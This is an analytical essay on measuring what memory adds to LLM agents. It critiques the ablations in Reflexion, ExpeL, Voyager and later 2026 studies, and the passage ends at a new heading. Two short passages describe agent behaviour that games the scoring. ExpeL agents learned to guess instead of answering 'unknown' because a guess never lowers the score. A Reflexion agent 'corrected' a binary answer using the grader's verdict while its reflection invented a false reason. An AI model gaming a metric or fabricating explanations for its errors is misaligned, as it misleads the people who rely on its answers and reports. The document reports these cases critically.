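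In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured speed and solution quality together. Their agents write and run code to build machine-learning models, usually with 30 minutes per task. In one run an agent keeps its session and files from task to task, and in the other it starts each task in a new session with a clean workspace. After each run, the researchers score every valid solution on hidden test data, track the best score reached by each minute, and average that over the 30 minutes. Suppose both instances finish with a solution worth 0.80, but the experienced instance has it by minute 5 and the fresh one by minute 20, and neither has a working solution before that. The averages are 0.80 × 25/30 = 0.67 and 0.80 × 10/30 = 0.27. The gain is the difference between them, 0.40, or 40 points on the paper's scale, even though the final solutions are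 equally good.

All five agents tested had a positive gain on this measure, from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. After a quarter of the time, the best solutions with memory were on average 24.0 points ahead of those without it. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead with memory. The extra speed did not come from trying more solutions, because four of the five agents submitted fewer valid ones with memory than without.

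The time limit therefore partly determines the gain. With these agents, the gain would be large if the test ended after seven and a half minutes and almost zero if it scored only the final solutions. For a deployed agent, the sensible limit is the one it has at work. A customer waiting in a chat window needs the agent to find the refund quickly, while final quality matters more for a report produced overnight.

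Gain can also be measured in money or tokens. SEA-Eval, a benchmark that *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) compares with its own, tracks token use alongside success over a sequence of tasks. A calculation in money or tokens should also count the cost of the notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calculates the average cost per use as the cost of building and maintaining the memory, divided by the number of uses, plus the cost of each query. If the support agent spent $12 of tokens on its refund notes and they save 20 cents a ticket, the savings cover that cost after 60 tickets, as long as the notes need no upkeep.

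Using fewer tokens doesn't always save time. In the same paper's tests on questions about long conversations, summarising the retrieved memories before answering cut the text that the model read from about 226 tokens to 44, but the median response time rose from 0.15 to 0.37 seconds.

An agent may also need less help from people. In the support example, a human colleague had to explain status code 7. If the fresh instance needs a correction on 12 tickets in 100 and the experienced one on 3, the company has gained something even if customers get the same answers. *Continual-ARC* (2026) accounts for this by lowering an agent's score for the feedback it uses.

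### Tasks that can show learning

The gain can only be as informative as the tasks used to measure it. Asawa and colleagues accept a sequence of tasks into their benchmark only if it meets three requirements.

The task needs headroom, meaning that a fresh instance must score well below the maximum for a reason that more training beforehand would not remove. Working with a company's undocumented database meets this condition, but resetting passwords probably doesn't, since a good model may handle nearly all resets on the first day.

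The tasks also need a shared structure that the agent has to discover for itself. In one of the benchmark's sequences, the agent receives 90 radio scans and reports after each one which parts of the band are occupied by transmitters, including those that are currently silent. However capable its model is, an agent can identify a silent transmitter only if it remembers earlier scans.

Finally, earlier tasks have to give the agent information it can use later, such as a score, an error message or a failed test. In the poker sequence, this information is the opponent's behaviour, since an opponent that calls every bet will keep doing so. One sequence, on a fictional disease, gives the agent no scores, so it has to learn by checking successive medical studies against each other.

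A chain of unrelated benchmark questions lacks shared structure and often leaves little room for improvement. Asawa's example is a series of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Solving a geometry problem doesn't necessarily help with the probability problem after it, and a strong model may solve both without any memory. A gain of zero on such a chain doesn't show that the agent is a poor learner, since there may have been nothing to learn.

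Asawa and colleagues go further, saying that their conditions rule out building sequences by chaining items from existing benchmarks. This is too strong, because their own coding sequence uses 19 bugs from SWE-bench, an existing collection of real software issues. They chose bugs from only two code repositories and from consecutive stretches of time, so what an agent learns from one bug can help with the next. Researchers can therefore build sequences from existing benchmarks if they select related items.

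On a larger scale, Guan and colleagues collected about 30,000 existing items in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. They used a language model to identify the skills each item requires and to judge which tasks would prepare an agent for others, then arranged 500 of the items into five sequences. In a check with a second model, the five preceding tasks covered 25.7% of the core skills a task required, compared with 20.4% in random order, so the deliberate ordering added only modest overlap. Agents that kept their history still scored higher than agents reset before each task in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject, which suggests that related items from one field can be enough to produce a gain.

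Other researchers design the tasks to be related. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent in a simulated home first does basic tasks such as putting a cup on a table, then advanced ones such as tidying a room, which combine more of the same actions. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares compositional streams, designed so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with naive streams, which do not guarantee such reuse. Memory designs differed more clearly in plasticity on the compositional streams than on the naive ones, which did little to distinguish them. On naive streams and held-out tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse.

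A stream built for reuse is therefore good for choosing between memory systems, but its gain will probably overstate what a deployed agent gets from its memory. Evaluating a deployed agent requires test tasks in the proportions that occur at work. If the support agent's notes produce a gain of 0.30 on refund tickets and none elsewhere, and one ticket in ten concerns a refund, the overall gain is 0.03.

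### Chance and task order

A model can give different answers to the same ticket, so a gain of two tickets in a hundred may be chance. Giving both instances identical tasks removes variation from the tasks, and running each instance several times shows how much variation remains. If the agent learns during the test, the order of the tasks matters too. The memory system in *LifeMem* (2026), with GPT-4o-mini as its model, scored 44.13 when similar tasks came together and 39.63 when the order was random. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly all their systems five times with memory, varying the order where the design allowed it, but ran each fresh baseline only once because order can't affect it. The baseline can still vary by chance, but the margins of error they report for the gain on each sequence are the same as those for the reward, as if the baseline were exact. Qin and colleagues repeated the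 comparison three times for only one agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, whose gain in search speed averaged 6.1 points and varied by up to 7.14. Normalized gain is especially sensitive to chance near the ceiling. If the invented Agent B had resolved one more ticket with its memory, its normalized gain would have been 0.25 and it would have overtaken Agent A.

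## What did removing memory show in Reflexion and ExpeL?

The comparison of an agent with and without its stored experience goes back to two 2023 systems, Reflexion and ExpeL. Their scores don't show what memory does for an agent today, because they came from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4. The experimental controls remain more useful than the scores. Between them, the two teams removed the memory, parts of the memory, and the experience that produced it. Later researchers have rerun some of these tests, and their results change the interpretation of the original findings.

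### Reflexion's loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that retries a failed task using written advice to itself. The system has three parts, each of which can be a language model. The actor attempts the task, and the evaluator scores the attempt, often as pass or fail. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the record of it, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The scaffold resets the task and adds the note to the actor's prompt for the next attempt. The loop ends when an attempt passes or the attempts run out. The memory usually holds only the last one to three notes, because the context windows of the time were small.

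In one example, the actor has to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated bedroom. It takes the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stands, but then goes to desk 2 and tries to switch on the lamp there. After failing, it writes in its reflection that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt it needs three actions.

The bedroom is from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household simulations. Shinn and colleagues gave a GPT-3 agent up to 12 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so the agent needed another way to recognise a hopeless attempt. A simple rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions.

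The control used the same model, prompt and rule for ending an attempt, but when the rule ended one, it reset the environment and started again without reflecting. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. Without them, it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and finished about 22 points behind. In many of the control's failures, the agent acted as if it held an object that it had never picked up. Reflection removed nearly all of these failures.

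A control that retries is essential here because a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The score therefore cannot fall as attempts accumulate, whatever the agent remembers. Comparing the score after the twelfth attempt with the score after the first would have credited the notes with any gain from the eleven extra tries.

### Replaying an attempt or explaining it

Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For their ablation, they gave the model the relevant passages with each question to test only its reasoning. One version of the agent had its most recent attempt in the prompt, word for word, and another also had a reflection. The version with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher.

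This is a more precise test than wiping the whole memory, because both versions remember the failure but only one has an explanation of it. A support agent could store either the full log of Monday's refund ticket or two lines about "adj2", and the same design would show whether writing the two lines is worthwhile.

Surprisingly, the baselines without memory never solved a question on a later attempt at a temperature of 0.7 if they had failed it on the first.

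The programming ablation removed two different parts. For code, the agent writes up to six tests of its own, runs its program against them, and reflects on the failures. Shinn and colleagues took 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust and ran GPT-4 in four versions:

| Version | Writes and runs tests | Reflects | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one answer | no | no | 60% |
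| Reflexion without tests | no | yes | 52% |
| Reflexion without reflection | yes | no | 60% |
| Full Reflexion | yes | yes | 68% |

The agent without tests could not tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. The agent without reflection saw which tests had failed but did no better than the base model. Shinn and colleagues concluded that trial-and-error debugging without reflection is ineffective on hard programs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 50 problems, where a difference of 8 points is four programs. Even if reflection had fixed four programs and broken none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

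Reflexion also works only as well as its evaluator. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Reflexion solved 91% and GPT-4 alone solved 80%. On MBPP, another such set, Reflexion solved 77.1% and GPT-4 alone solved 80.1%. Most of this contrast comes from the tests the agent wrote to check its own programs. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, so the agent often stopped early with a faulty program. On HumanEval, 1.4% were wrong. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a described product, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the reflections were not helping. A much weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

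### The grader's verdict

Between attempts at a HotPotQA question, a grader compares the agent's answer with the correct one and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) object in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that a deployed agent has no such grader, and that anyone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same 100 questions, without documents to consult, for up to two rounds of self-correction. When they used the correct answers to choose which questions to retry, GPT-4 rose from 49 right to 59. When the model had to decide whether to keep each answer, it still had 49 right after one round and fell to 43 after two. GPT-3.5 went from 26 to 29 when the correct answers were used and to 25 when they weren't.

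Much of the labels' benefit comes from protecting right answers. An agent stops when told its answer is correct, but without that label it may go on to replace a right answer with a wrong one. On a larger set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They left HotPotQA out of that analysis because 100 questions were too few.

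The grader's verdict can also reveal the answer when a question has only two possible answers. Shinn and colleagues write that Reflexion corrects mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer", which is literally true, since the grader returns a single word. But one question in their appendix asks which of two musicians, Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, has been in more bands. The agent answers Doherty and the grader returns "incorrect". On the next attempt the agent counts seven bands for each man, a tie, and answers Craig, which the grader accepts. The accompanying reflection blames the mistake on confusing past and present bands, and an evaluator who looked only at the scores would count the correction as learning.

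The objection is strong against the HotPotQA scores but weaker against the ablation, where both versions got the same verdicts. The verdicts alone can't explain the 8-point gap between the versions, though the reflection may have helped the agent act on what a verdict implied. The objection also applies less to the other experiments, because in ALFWorld the environment itself shows when a task is done, as a real kitchen would, and the Rust agent wrote its own tests.

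Huang and colleagues recommend using outside feedback wherever it exists, such as a program's actual output and error messages. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, likewise concludes that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback. It found no earlier work in which a prompted model's comments on its own answers were enough for it to correct them in general tasks. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) suggests that this is because a model that rereads its own answer gets no new information, so revising is little different from generating again. The Rust agent's 52% score without its tests fits this explanation.

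A test of a deployed agent should therefore give it only the feedback it would get on the job. The support agent gets some feedback, such as a query that returns nothing or a customer who writes back to complain, but it has no grader that checks every reply before the customer reads it.

### Does a plain retry do as well?

Reflexion's advantage also depends on how well the memoryless control retries. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave several methods the same dollar budget and let each retry its unsolved problems until the money ran out. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on HumanEval, HotPotQA and Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Within that budget, asking the model to reason step by step, and asking again after a wrong answer, beat Reflexion on all three benchmarks. Reflections are expensive because they lengthen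 every later prompt. On Game of 24, retries succeeded more often at a higher temperature, presumably because the attempts differed more.

Potamitis and Arora concede that Reflexion would have overtaken plain retrying on HumanEval with a larger budget. They also concede that their method needs a way to recognise a right answer, which isn't available in real use for questions like HotPotQA's. Huang and colleagues' objection therefore applies to their method too.

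Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, repeated the original Reflexion comparison more carefully. In their design the agent with reflections and the agent without share the same first attempt, so any gap between them must arise afterwards. They then allow both the same number of further attempts. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks solved so far was:

| | First attempt | Third attempt | Last attempt |
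|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, plain retry | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| HotPotQA, with reflections | 36% | 46% | 49% |
| ALFWorld, plain retry | 56.7% | 67.2% | 74.6% |
| ALFWorld, with reflections | 56.7% | 76.1% | 76.1% |

The last attempt is the fifth on HotPotQA and the sixth on ALFWorld. The 2023 baselines never correctly answered a question on a retry after failing it, but this baseline did so for 14 of 64 failed questions without any memory. The models and settings differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a control that never improves by retrying now looks unusual, and it would have made the reflections look more useful than they were.

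On ALFWorld, the gain from reflection depends heavily on how many attempts the evaluator allows. After three attempts, the agent with reflections is 8.9 points ahead of plain retrying. After six, it is 1.5 points ahead, or two of the 134 tasks, because it solved nothing new after its third attempt while plain retrying kept solving more. The agent with reflections completed 15 tasks that plain retrying missed, but missed 13 that plain retrying completed.

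Bai and colleagues found that an agent without notes often repeats a failed sequence of actions exactly, and none of the 461 exact repeats they recorded on the two benchmarks succeeded. Reflections cut such repeats from 37.6% of later attempts to 10.9% on ALFWorld, and from 20.0% to 4.9% on HotPotQA. But most of the changed attempts failed too, and a reflection that misjudges the cause of a failure can lead the agent to persist with the wrong approach. In one WebShop task, the agent needed a foundation in a particular shade. It found the shade on the wrong product, tried another product without the shade, and then went back and bought the wrong product four more times. When the scaffold withheld the notes before a random quarter of the attempts, the agent completed 81.3% of the ALFWorld tasks. This was more than when it always or never had the notes, but with 134 tasks, either difference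 could be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues also ran Reflexion with three newer models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a set of small tasks on web pages. It beat plain retrying in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark, but only one lead was clearly larger than chance would produce. In that case, GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop solved 55 of 100 goals with reflections and 39 without. It also used about 78,500 tokens per goal with reflections, against 21,700 without, because the researchers equalised the number of attempts and not the number of tokens. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, reflections lowered the score on both benchmarks. Two more recent memory methods, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, which they adapted to learn only from failures at the current task, also did better than plain retrying in some combinations and worse in others.

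### Memory that ends with the task

All of these tests give the agent another try at a task it has just failed. Reflexion keeps its notes only for that task and starts the next one with an empty memory. If an evaluator ran Reflexion for a month and then compared it with a fresh instance on new tasks, the gain would be zero because the two instances would be identical. Keeping the old notes would hardly help, because a detail such as the lamp being on desk 1 would be misleading in another bedroom.

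The support agent's note about "adj2" is different, since it helps with every later refund. A Reflexion-style note would record how to answer one particular customer's ticket, and would pay off only if the agent could take back its reply and answer the same ticket again. Some work does allow this. A coding agent can rerun a failing build all afternoon. But improvement within a task is a property of the scaffold, and the agent has it in full on its first day. It tells an evaluator nothing about what a deployed agent has accumulated since. (Reflexion has also served as a baseline in Minecraft, for Voyager.)

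Zhao and colleagues designed ExpeL to carry lessons from one task to another. Bai and colleagues left it out of their comparison because their rules let an agent learn only from failures at the current task, and ExpeL also needs successes.

### How ExpeL learns and how Zhao and colleagues tested it

ExpeL works in three stages. In the first, the agent uses Reflexion to practise on a set of training tasks, with up to three retries per task, and the scaffold saves the record of every attempt, successful or not.

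In the second stage a stronger model, GPT-4, turns these records into a numbered list of general rules, which Zhao and colleagues call insights. Its input is the current list plus either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a batch of successes at different tasks. It can ADD a rule, or EDIT, UPVOTE or DOWNVOTE an existing one. A new rule starts with a count of two. Each upvote or edit adds one, each downvote subtracts one, and a rule that reaches zero is removed. The counts are meant to keep a rule drawn from one lucky success from lasting long, since a successful attempt can still contain bad moves. One of the ALFWorld rules is that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet.

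In the third stage, the test, the agent now runs on GPT-3.5 and gets one attempt at a new task. Its prompt contains the whole list of insights and the records of a few past successes, which a search picks for their similarity to the new task. These records replace the worked examples that the researchers would otherwise have chosen by hand. The memoryless control, called ReAct after its prompting method, is the same agent with the hand-picked examples and no insights. In ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

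Zhao and colleagues trained the agent on one half of each benchmark and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves, so it never practiced on the tasks used to test it. The agent also wrote nothing to memory during the test. This design is much closer than Reflexion's to the comparison a deployed agent needs, which is between a frozen memory and no memory on new tasks. It also partly answers the objection about graders, because the agent learned from verdicts only during training and got no second try at the test.

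| Test | No memory | Insights only | Past successes only | Full ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions right | 28% | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 40% | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| WebShop, average reward from 0 to 1 | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.67 | 0.701 |

ExpeL's full agent beat the memoryless one by 11 points on HotPotQA, 19 points on ALFWorld and 0.036 on WebShop, closing 15%, 32% and 11% of the gap to a perfect score. Insights helped more than past successes on HotPotQA, where the agent has to work out how to search, and past successes helped more on ALFWorld, where it has to issue the right actions in the right order. The two were about equally useful on WebShop, where the agent got 37% of purchases fully correct with insights alone and 38% with past successes alone.

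Zhao and colleagues call the two halves synergistic, but only the WebShop figures support that, and the amounts there are small. On HotPotQA the separate gains of 8 and 3 points add up exactly to the full agent's gain. On ALFWorld they add up to 25 points, but the full agent gained 19, so the agent partly learns the same things from both halves. Because of this overlap, a component's measured contribution depends on the test. Adding insights to an agent with no memory raised its ALFWorld score by 10 points, but removing them from the full agent lowered it by only 4. The first test alone would lead an evaluator to overrate the insights, and the second alone would lead them to conclude that the insights were nearly worthless.

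The full agent also did worse on some of ALFWorld's six types of task, which the average doesn't show. On cleaning tasks, the full agent completed 74%, and the agent with insights alone 87%. On cooling tasks, the full agent completed 67%, and the agent with no memory 71%. ALFWorld has only 134 tasks, so each type contains few and none of these differences is reliable. Still, a deployed agent's memory could easily help with one kind of job and hinder another.

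Zhao and colleagues also ran Reflexion on the same tasks. On ALFWorld, it completed 40.3% at the first attempt and 54.4% after three retries, while ExpeL completed 59.0% at its first attempt. On HotPotQA, Reflexion after three retries and ExpeL without retries scored about the same, at 40% and 39%. Letting ExpeL retry with reflections raised its ALFWorld score to 64.2%, a smaller gain than Reflexion's, which started lower. The study had no control that retried without reflections, so it is unknown how much of either gain came from the reflections. Reflexion's 54.4% is also far below the 130 of 134 tasks in Shinn and colleagues' test, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the later test used a different model, allowed 20 actions instead of 30, and stopped after four attempts.

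### Where the insights came from

ExpeL's memory makes the agent's prompt much longer. On HotPotQA, the agent used an average of about 4,300 tokens per attempt with memory and 1,300 without it. Some of the gain might therefore come from having more text, examples or advice of any kind. Several of Zhao and colleagues' ablations are relevant to this possibility.

On ALFWorld, ExpeL compared three ways of choosing which past successes to show the agent. The agent completed 59.0% of tasks when the scaffold used its usual method, choosing successes from similar tasks. It completed 48.5% when the scaffold chose successes that matched the agent's latest reasoning step, and 42.5% when the scaffold chose them at random, barely more than the 40.0% it completed with no memory. The agent's past successes therefore helped very little unless the scaffold chose relevant ones. Later researchers have gone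 further and given agents deliberately corrupted memories.

On HotPotQA they changed the insights:

| Source of the insights | Questions right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, from practice (full ExpeL) | 39.0% |
| A person, after studying the agent's mistakes | 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5, from practice | 32.0% |
| GPT-4, from practice and Reflexion's notes | 29.0% |
| No memory (ReAct) | 28.0% |

Hand-written rules recovered 4 of the 11 points. They told the agent, for example, not to repeat an earlier search and to look closely at the suggestions returned when a search finds nothing. Such rules are a sensible control for any deployed agent, because a company doesn't need a memory system if adding ten lines to the prompt gives the same improvement. But only one person wrote the list, and a better writer might have closed more of the gap. That person also drew on the agent's recorded failures, so the rules still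 came from the agent's experience, though a human distilled them instead of a model.

The 29.0% result is the clearest evidence that memory from one task does not carry over to the next. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the reflections the agent had written during practice, in addition to the records of its attempts, and nearly the whole gain disappeared. They suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations, which then made the rules worse. The example of the two musicians shows how that could happen. A reflection explains why an answer was wrong, but if the agent was guessing, the explanation is made up. Such an explanation is harmless or even useful on the same question, but it is bad advice as a general rule for other questions.

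In ExpeL, GPT-4's rules added 11 points and GPT-3.5's added 4, though both models worked from the same practice records. The memoryless control did not use GPT-4. Perhaps the insights are mostly GPT-4's general knowledge about answering questions, passed down to a weaker model, and have little to do with the agent's experience.

Zhao and colleagues ran a control to test whether the insights simply came from GPT-4's existing knowledge. One version of the agent did no practice and drew its insights, through the same extraction step, only from the worked examples that people had written for the prompt. If existing knowledge were the source, these insights should have helped too, but this version did no better than the agent with no memory. A third version practised without retries, so it had fewer successes to learn from and no pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same question. It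 scored well above the version without practice and below the full agent, so the gain grew with the amount and variety of experience. The experiment was small and used one benchmark, and a handful of worked examples may just give GPT-4 too little to write about, but few later studies of agent memory have a control that tests this question so directly.

One of the HotPotQA rules the agent learned from practice advises that, if several searches fail, the answer may be in the results already seen. Agents with this rule stopped ending their attempts with "unknown" and gave their best guess. One question asked which team a player nicknamed "Scat" had led to victory in 1939. The agent had come across only one candidate, a player from that year, so it named his team and was right. HotPotQA scores a wrong answer the same as "unknown", so guessing is always the better policy. Zhao and colleagues don't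 report how much of the 11 points came from guessing. This is learning in Mitchell's sense, since performance rose on the measure in use. But a billing agent that guessed when it couldn't find a refund would be more dangerous to its employer than one that said it couldn't find it.

### Taking insights to a different benchmark

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether insights carry over to a different task. They moved insights from HotPotQA to FEVER, which uses the same search tool but asks the agent to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or has too little information. GPT-4 rewrote the insights as a paragraph of advice for FEVER, guided by a few worked FEVER examples. The agent had no past successes to draw on, so this advice was its only memory.

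With rules adapted from HotPotQA, the ExpeL agent judged 70% of the FEVER claims correctly, against 63% for the agent with no memory. This headline gain of 7 points combines the effects of practice on HotPotQA and of GPT-4 reading the FEVER examples. There was no control in which GPT-4 wrote advice from the FEVER examples alone, which would have separated the two. The closest comparison is an agent whose rules GPT-4 rewrote without seeing any FEVER examples. It reached 65%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gain most clearly due to HotPotQA experience is 2 points and could be zero.

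## What did removing the skill library show in Voyager and later agents?

Reflexion and ExpeL store advice, which the model has to turn into actions again on every task. An agent with a skill library stores the procedure itself, so once it has worked out how to smelt iron, it can run the same program the next time. Voyager (2023) tested such a library in a Minecraft agent. Its ablation showed a modest effect, but a later survey credited the library with a much larger one.

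### How Voyager builds its library

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials in an open world and craft them into better tools. The agent acts by writing short programs that a bot runs in the game. GPT-4 proposes each task itself, using a prompt that tells it to discover as many diverse things as possible and describes the bot's inventory, its surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.

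For each task, GPT-4 writes a program and the bot runs it. GPT-4 then revises the program using any code errors and messages from the game, such as one saying that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. A separate GPT-4 call checks the bot's state to decide whether the task is complete, and suggests a fix if it isn't. A program that passes this check goes into the skill library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

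The scaffold files each program under a short description of what it does. For each new task, it finds the five programs whose descriptions best match a rough plan for the task and copies them into GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 can call these programs from a new one, so a program for making an iron pickaxe can reuse earlier ones for mining and smelting. In 309 test searches, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time. The completion check was less dependable because it relies on a model's judgement. For example, it sometimes didn't accept spider string as proof that the bot had killed a spider.

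### Progress through the tools

Minecraft players normally make wooden tools first, then stone, iron and diamond ones. Wang and colleagues counted how many prompting iterations, or rounds of code-writing by GPT-4, each agent needed to reach each level. They ran every agent three times, with a limit of 160 iterations. One comparison agent was their Minecraft version of AutoGPT, rebuilt on GPT-4. AutoGPT is a popular program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them.

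| Tool level | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 92 ± 72 |
| Stone | 11 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 94 ± 72 |
| Iron | 21 ± 7 | 29 ± 11 | 135 ± 103 |
| Diamond | 102, in one run of three | never | never |

With its library, Voyager reached wooden tools slightly faster and stone tools slightly slower than without it. It reached iron tools eight iterations sooner, but results varied by about that much between runs. Only one of the six runs reached diamond tools, and it had the library. That is also weak evidence, because if the library made no difference, a single success would still come from a run with the library half the time.

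Both versions started with no saved programs to reuse, so the library could hardly have helped early in a run. Wang and colleagues report that the version without a library tended to stop finding new items late in a run, when a library should begin to matter. Other parts of Voyager had larger and earlier effects. Replacing the curriculum with randomly chosen tasks cut the number of items discovered by 93%, and removing the completion check cut it by 73%.

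Voyager without its skill library still had some stored experience, because the curriculum's prompt listed the tasks the agent had completed and failed. The ablation therefore measures what the saved programs added to an agent that already had a record of its progress, rather than to a fresh instance.

### Four tasks in a new world

A second test is closer to comparing a deployed agent with a fresh instance, because Voyager had already built its library. Wang and colleagues emptied the bot's inventory, put it in a new world, and gave it four tasks it had not done before, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for every version of Voyager and AutoGPT. The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts out of three in brackets.

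| Task | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | none (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its skill library and in 11 of 12 without it. One extra failure could easily be chance, and an agent that already succeeds in 11 of 12 attempts has almost no room to improve. The library had a clearer effect on speed, cutting the average number of iterations on every task by between 22% and 47%.

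These averages cover successful attempts only. AutoGPT's 30 iterations for the golden sword come from one success, and counting its two failures at the 50-iteration limit would raise the average to about 43. Likewise, the 36 iterations for the diamond pickaxe without a library leave out the failed attempt. Counting it at the limit raises the average to about 41, so the table slightly understates the library's benefit on that task.

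Based on three runs per cell, the library mostly made Voyager faster. Most attempts with the library would probably have finished within 25 iterations and most attempts without it probably would not, so a limit of 25 would have turned much of the difference in speed into a difference in success.

### The 15.3-fold speed-up

Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that Voyager reaches key tool levels up to 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. That figure is AutoGPT's average of 92 iterations to the first wooden tool divided by Voyager's 6. AutoGPT lacks Voyager's skill library, curriculum and completion check, so the ratio measures the combined effect of all three. AutoGPT's three runs also varied widely, with a spread of 72 iterations around the average.

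Without its skill library, Voyager needed 7 iterations instead of 6, so it was still about 13 times faster than AutoGPT. Even at the iron level, it needed only 1.4 times as many iterations without the library. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) wrongly states that Voyager became 15.3 times slower without the library, and concludes that "the skill library was the performance". A table elsewhere in the survey correctly describes the 15.3 as a comparison with earlier Minecraft agents.

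### Giving the library to another agent

Without a skill library, AutoGPT succeeded in none of its 12 attempts in the new world. When Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library, it succeeded in four of 12, two for the compass and one each for the pickaxe and the sword. If the library made no difference and the attempts were independent, all four successes would come from the attempts with the library about one time in 21.

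An agent may do worse after its library is wiped because the programs were useful, or because its scaffold works badly with an empty library. Moving Voyager's library to AutoGPT distinguishes between these explanations. AutoGPT's scaffold was not built around a library, so disruption can't explain why it improved when it got one. The improvement also shows that another agent can use the programs without the other things Voyager stored, such as its list of completed tasks.

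But the library accounted for only part of the difference between the two agents. Voyager without its library succeeded 11 times, while AutoGPT with the library succeeded 4 times. The completion check is a likely reason, since AutoGPT counted a subgoal as done whenever its code ran without an error. The same library added four successes to AutoGPT and one to Voyager, so an evaluator can't infer from a transplant how much the library helps the agent that wrote it.

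The company with the support agent could run a similar test by installing the refund program in another vendor's agent. If that agent finds refunds in two queries, the program is enough by itself. If the agent still searches through the tables, the first agent probably also relied on its notes, or on a scaffold that brought up the program at the right moment.

### Agent-written procedures on current models

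In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to Minecraft with much stronger models. Their agent keeps a full record of what it saw and did, notes about the world, a current plan, and procedures that it writes for itself. When the agent dies, it loses its inventory but keeps its memory for its next life. In one run the agent cut a staircase by hand and then wrote a procedure for cutting a single step, which it used 60 times. It also traced a death in lava to the moment when a procedure released the sneak key, and disabled that procedure in a later life.

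Su and colleagues measured progress in milestones, with 10 on the way to mining a diamond and 24 on the way to killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They averaged three runs for each condition:

| GPT-5.6-Sol | Diamond, of 10 | Dragon, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Without agent-written procedures | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Without stored images | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| No persistent memory | 4.0 | 6.0 |

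Without its procedures, the agent reached 1.0 and 1.7 fewer milestones, a modest part of the 5.7 and 4.7 that the whole memory added. Removing its stored images reduced the count more. A stronger model, GPT-6-Astra, fell from 10 diamond milestones to 9 without its procedures. The agents without procedures still had their notes and the record of past actions, which probably made up for some of the loss.

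Su and colleagues also gave agents new tasks with and without the scripts from an earlier life, running each task five times per condition. Every agent completed its task, but agents with the scripts needed 30% fewer steps to make an iron shield, 26% fewer to cook meat and 7% fewer to climb out of a hole. As with Voyager three years earlier, the saved procedures made agents faster at tasks they could already complete without them.

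A Minecraft agent's memory can also hold facts that are true of only one world. Su and colleagues asked fresh agents to find ore in a world that another agent had already explored. Agents given the earlier agent's memory succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, compared with 1 of 12 without it, chiefly because the memory recorded where the ore was. Wang and colleagues used a new world, where such facts don't help, so their test isolates procedures better.

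The time savings also appear outside games. *PithTrain* (2026), which describes software for training language models, tests an agent on two recurring engineering jobs with and without written procedures for them. For the runs without procedures, the developers deleted them from both the current files and the repository's version history, where the agent could have found them. All 12 runs succeeded, but with the procedures the agent took 70% fewer turns on one job and 52% fewer on the other. These procedures came with the repository, so in a test of a deployed agent they would belong to the scaffold, but clearing the version history is still a precaution worth copying.

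### Skills written by agents and by people

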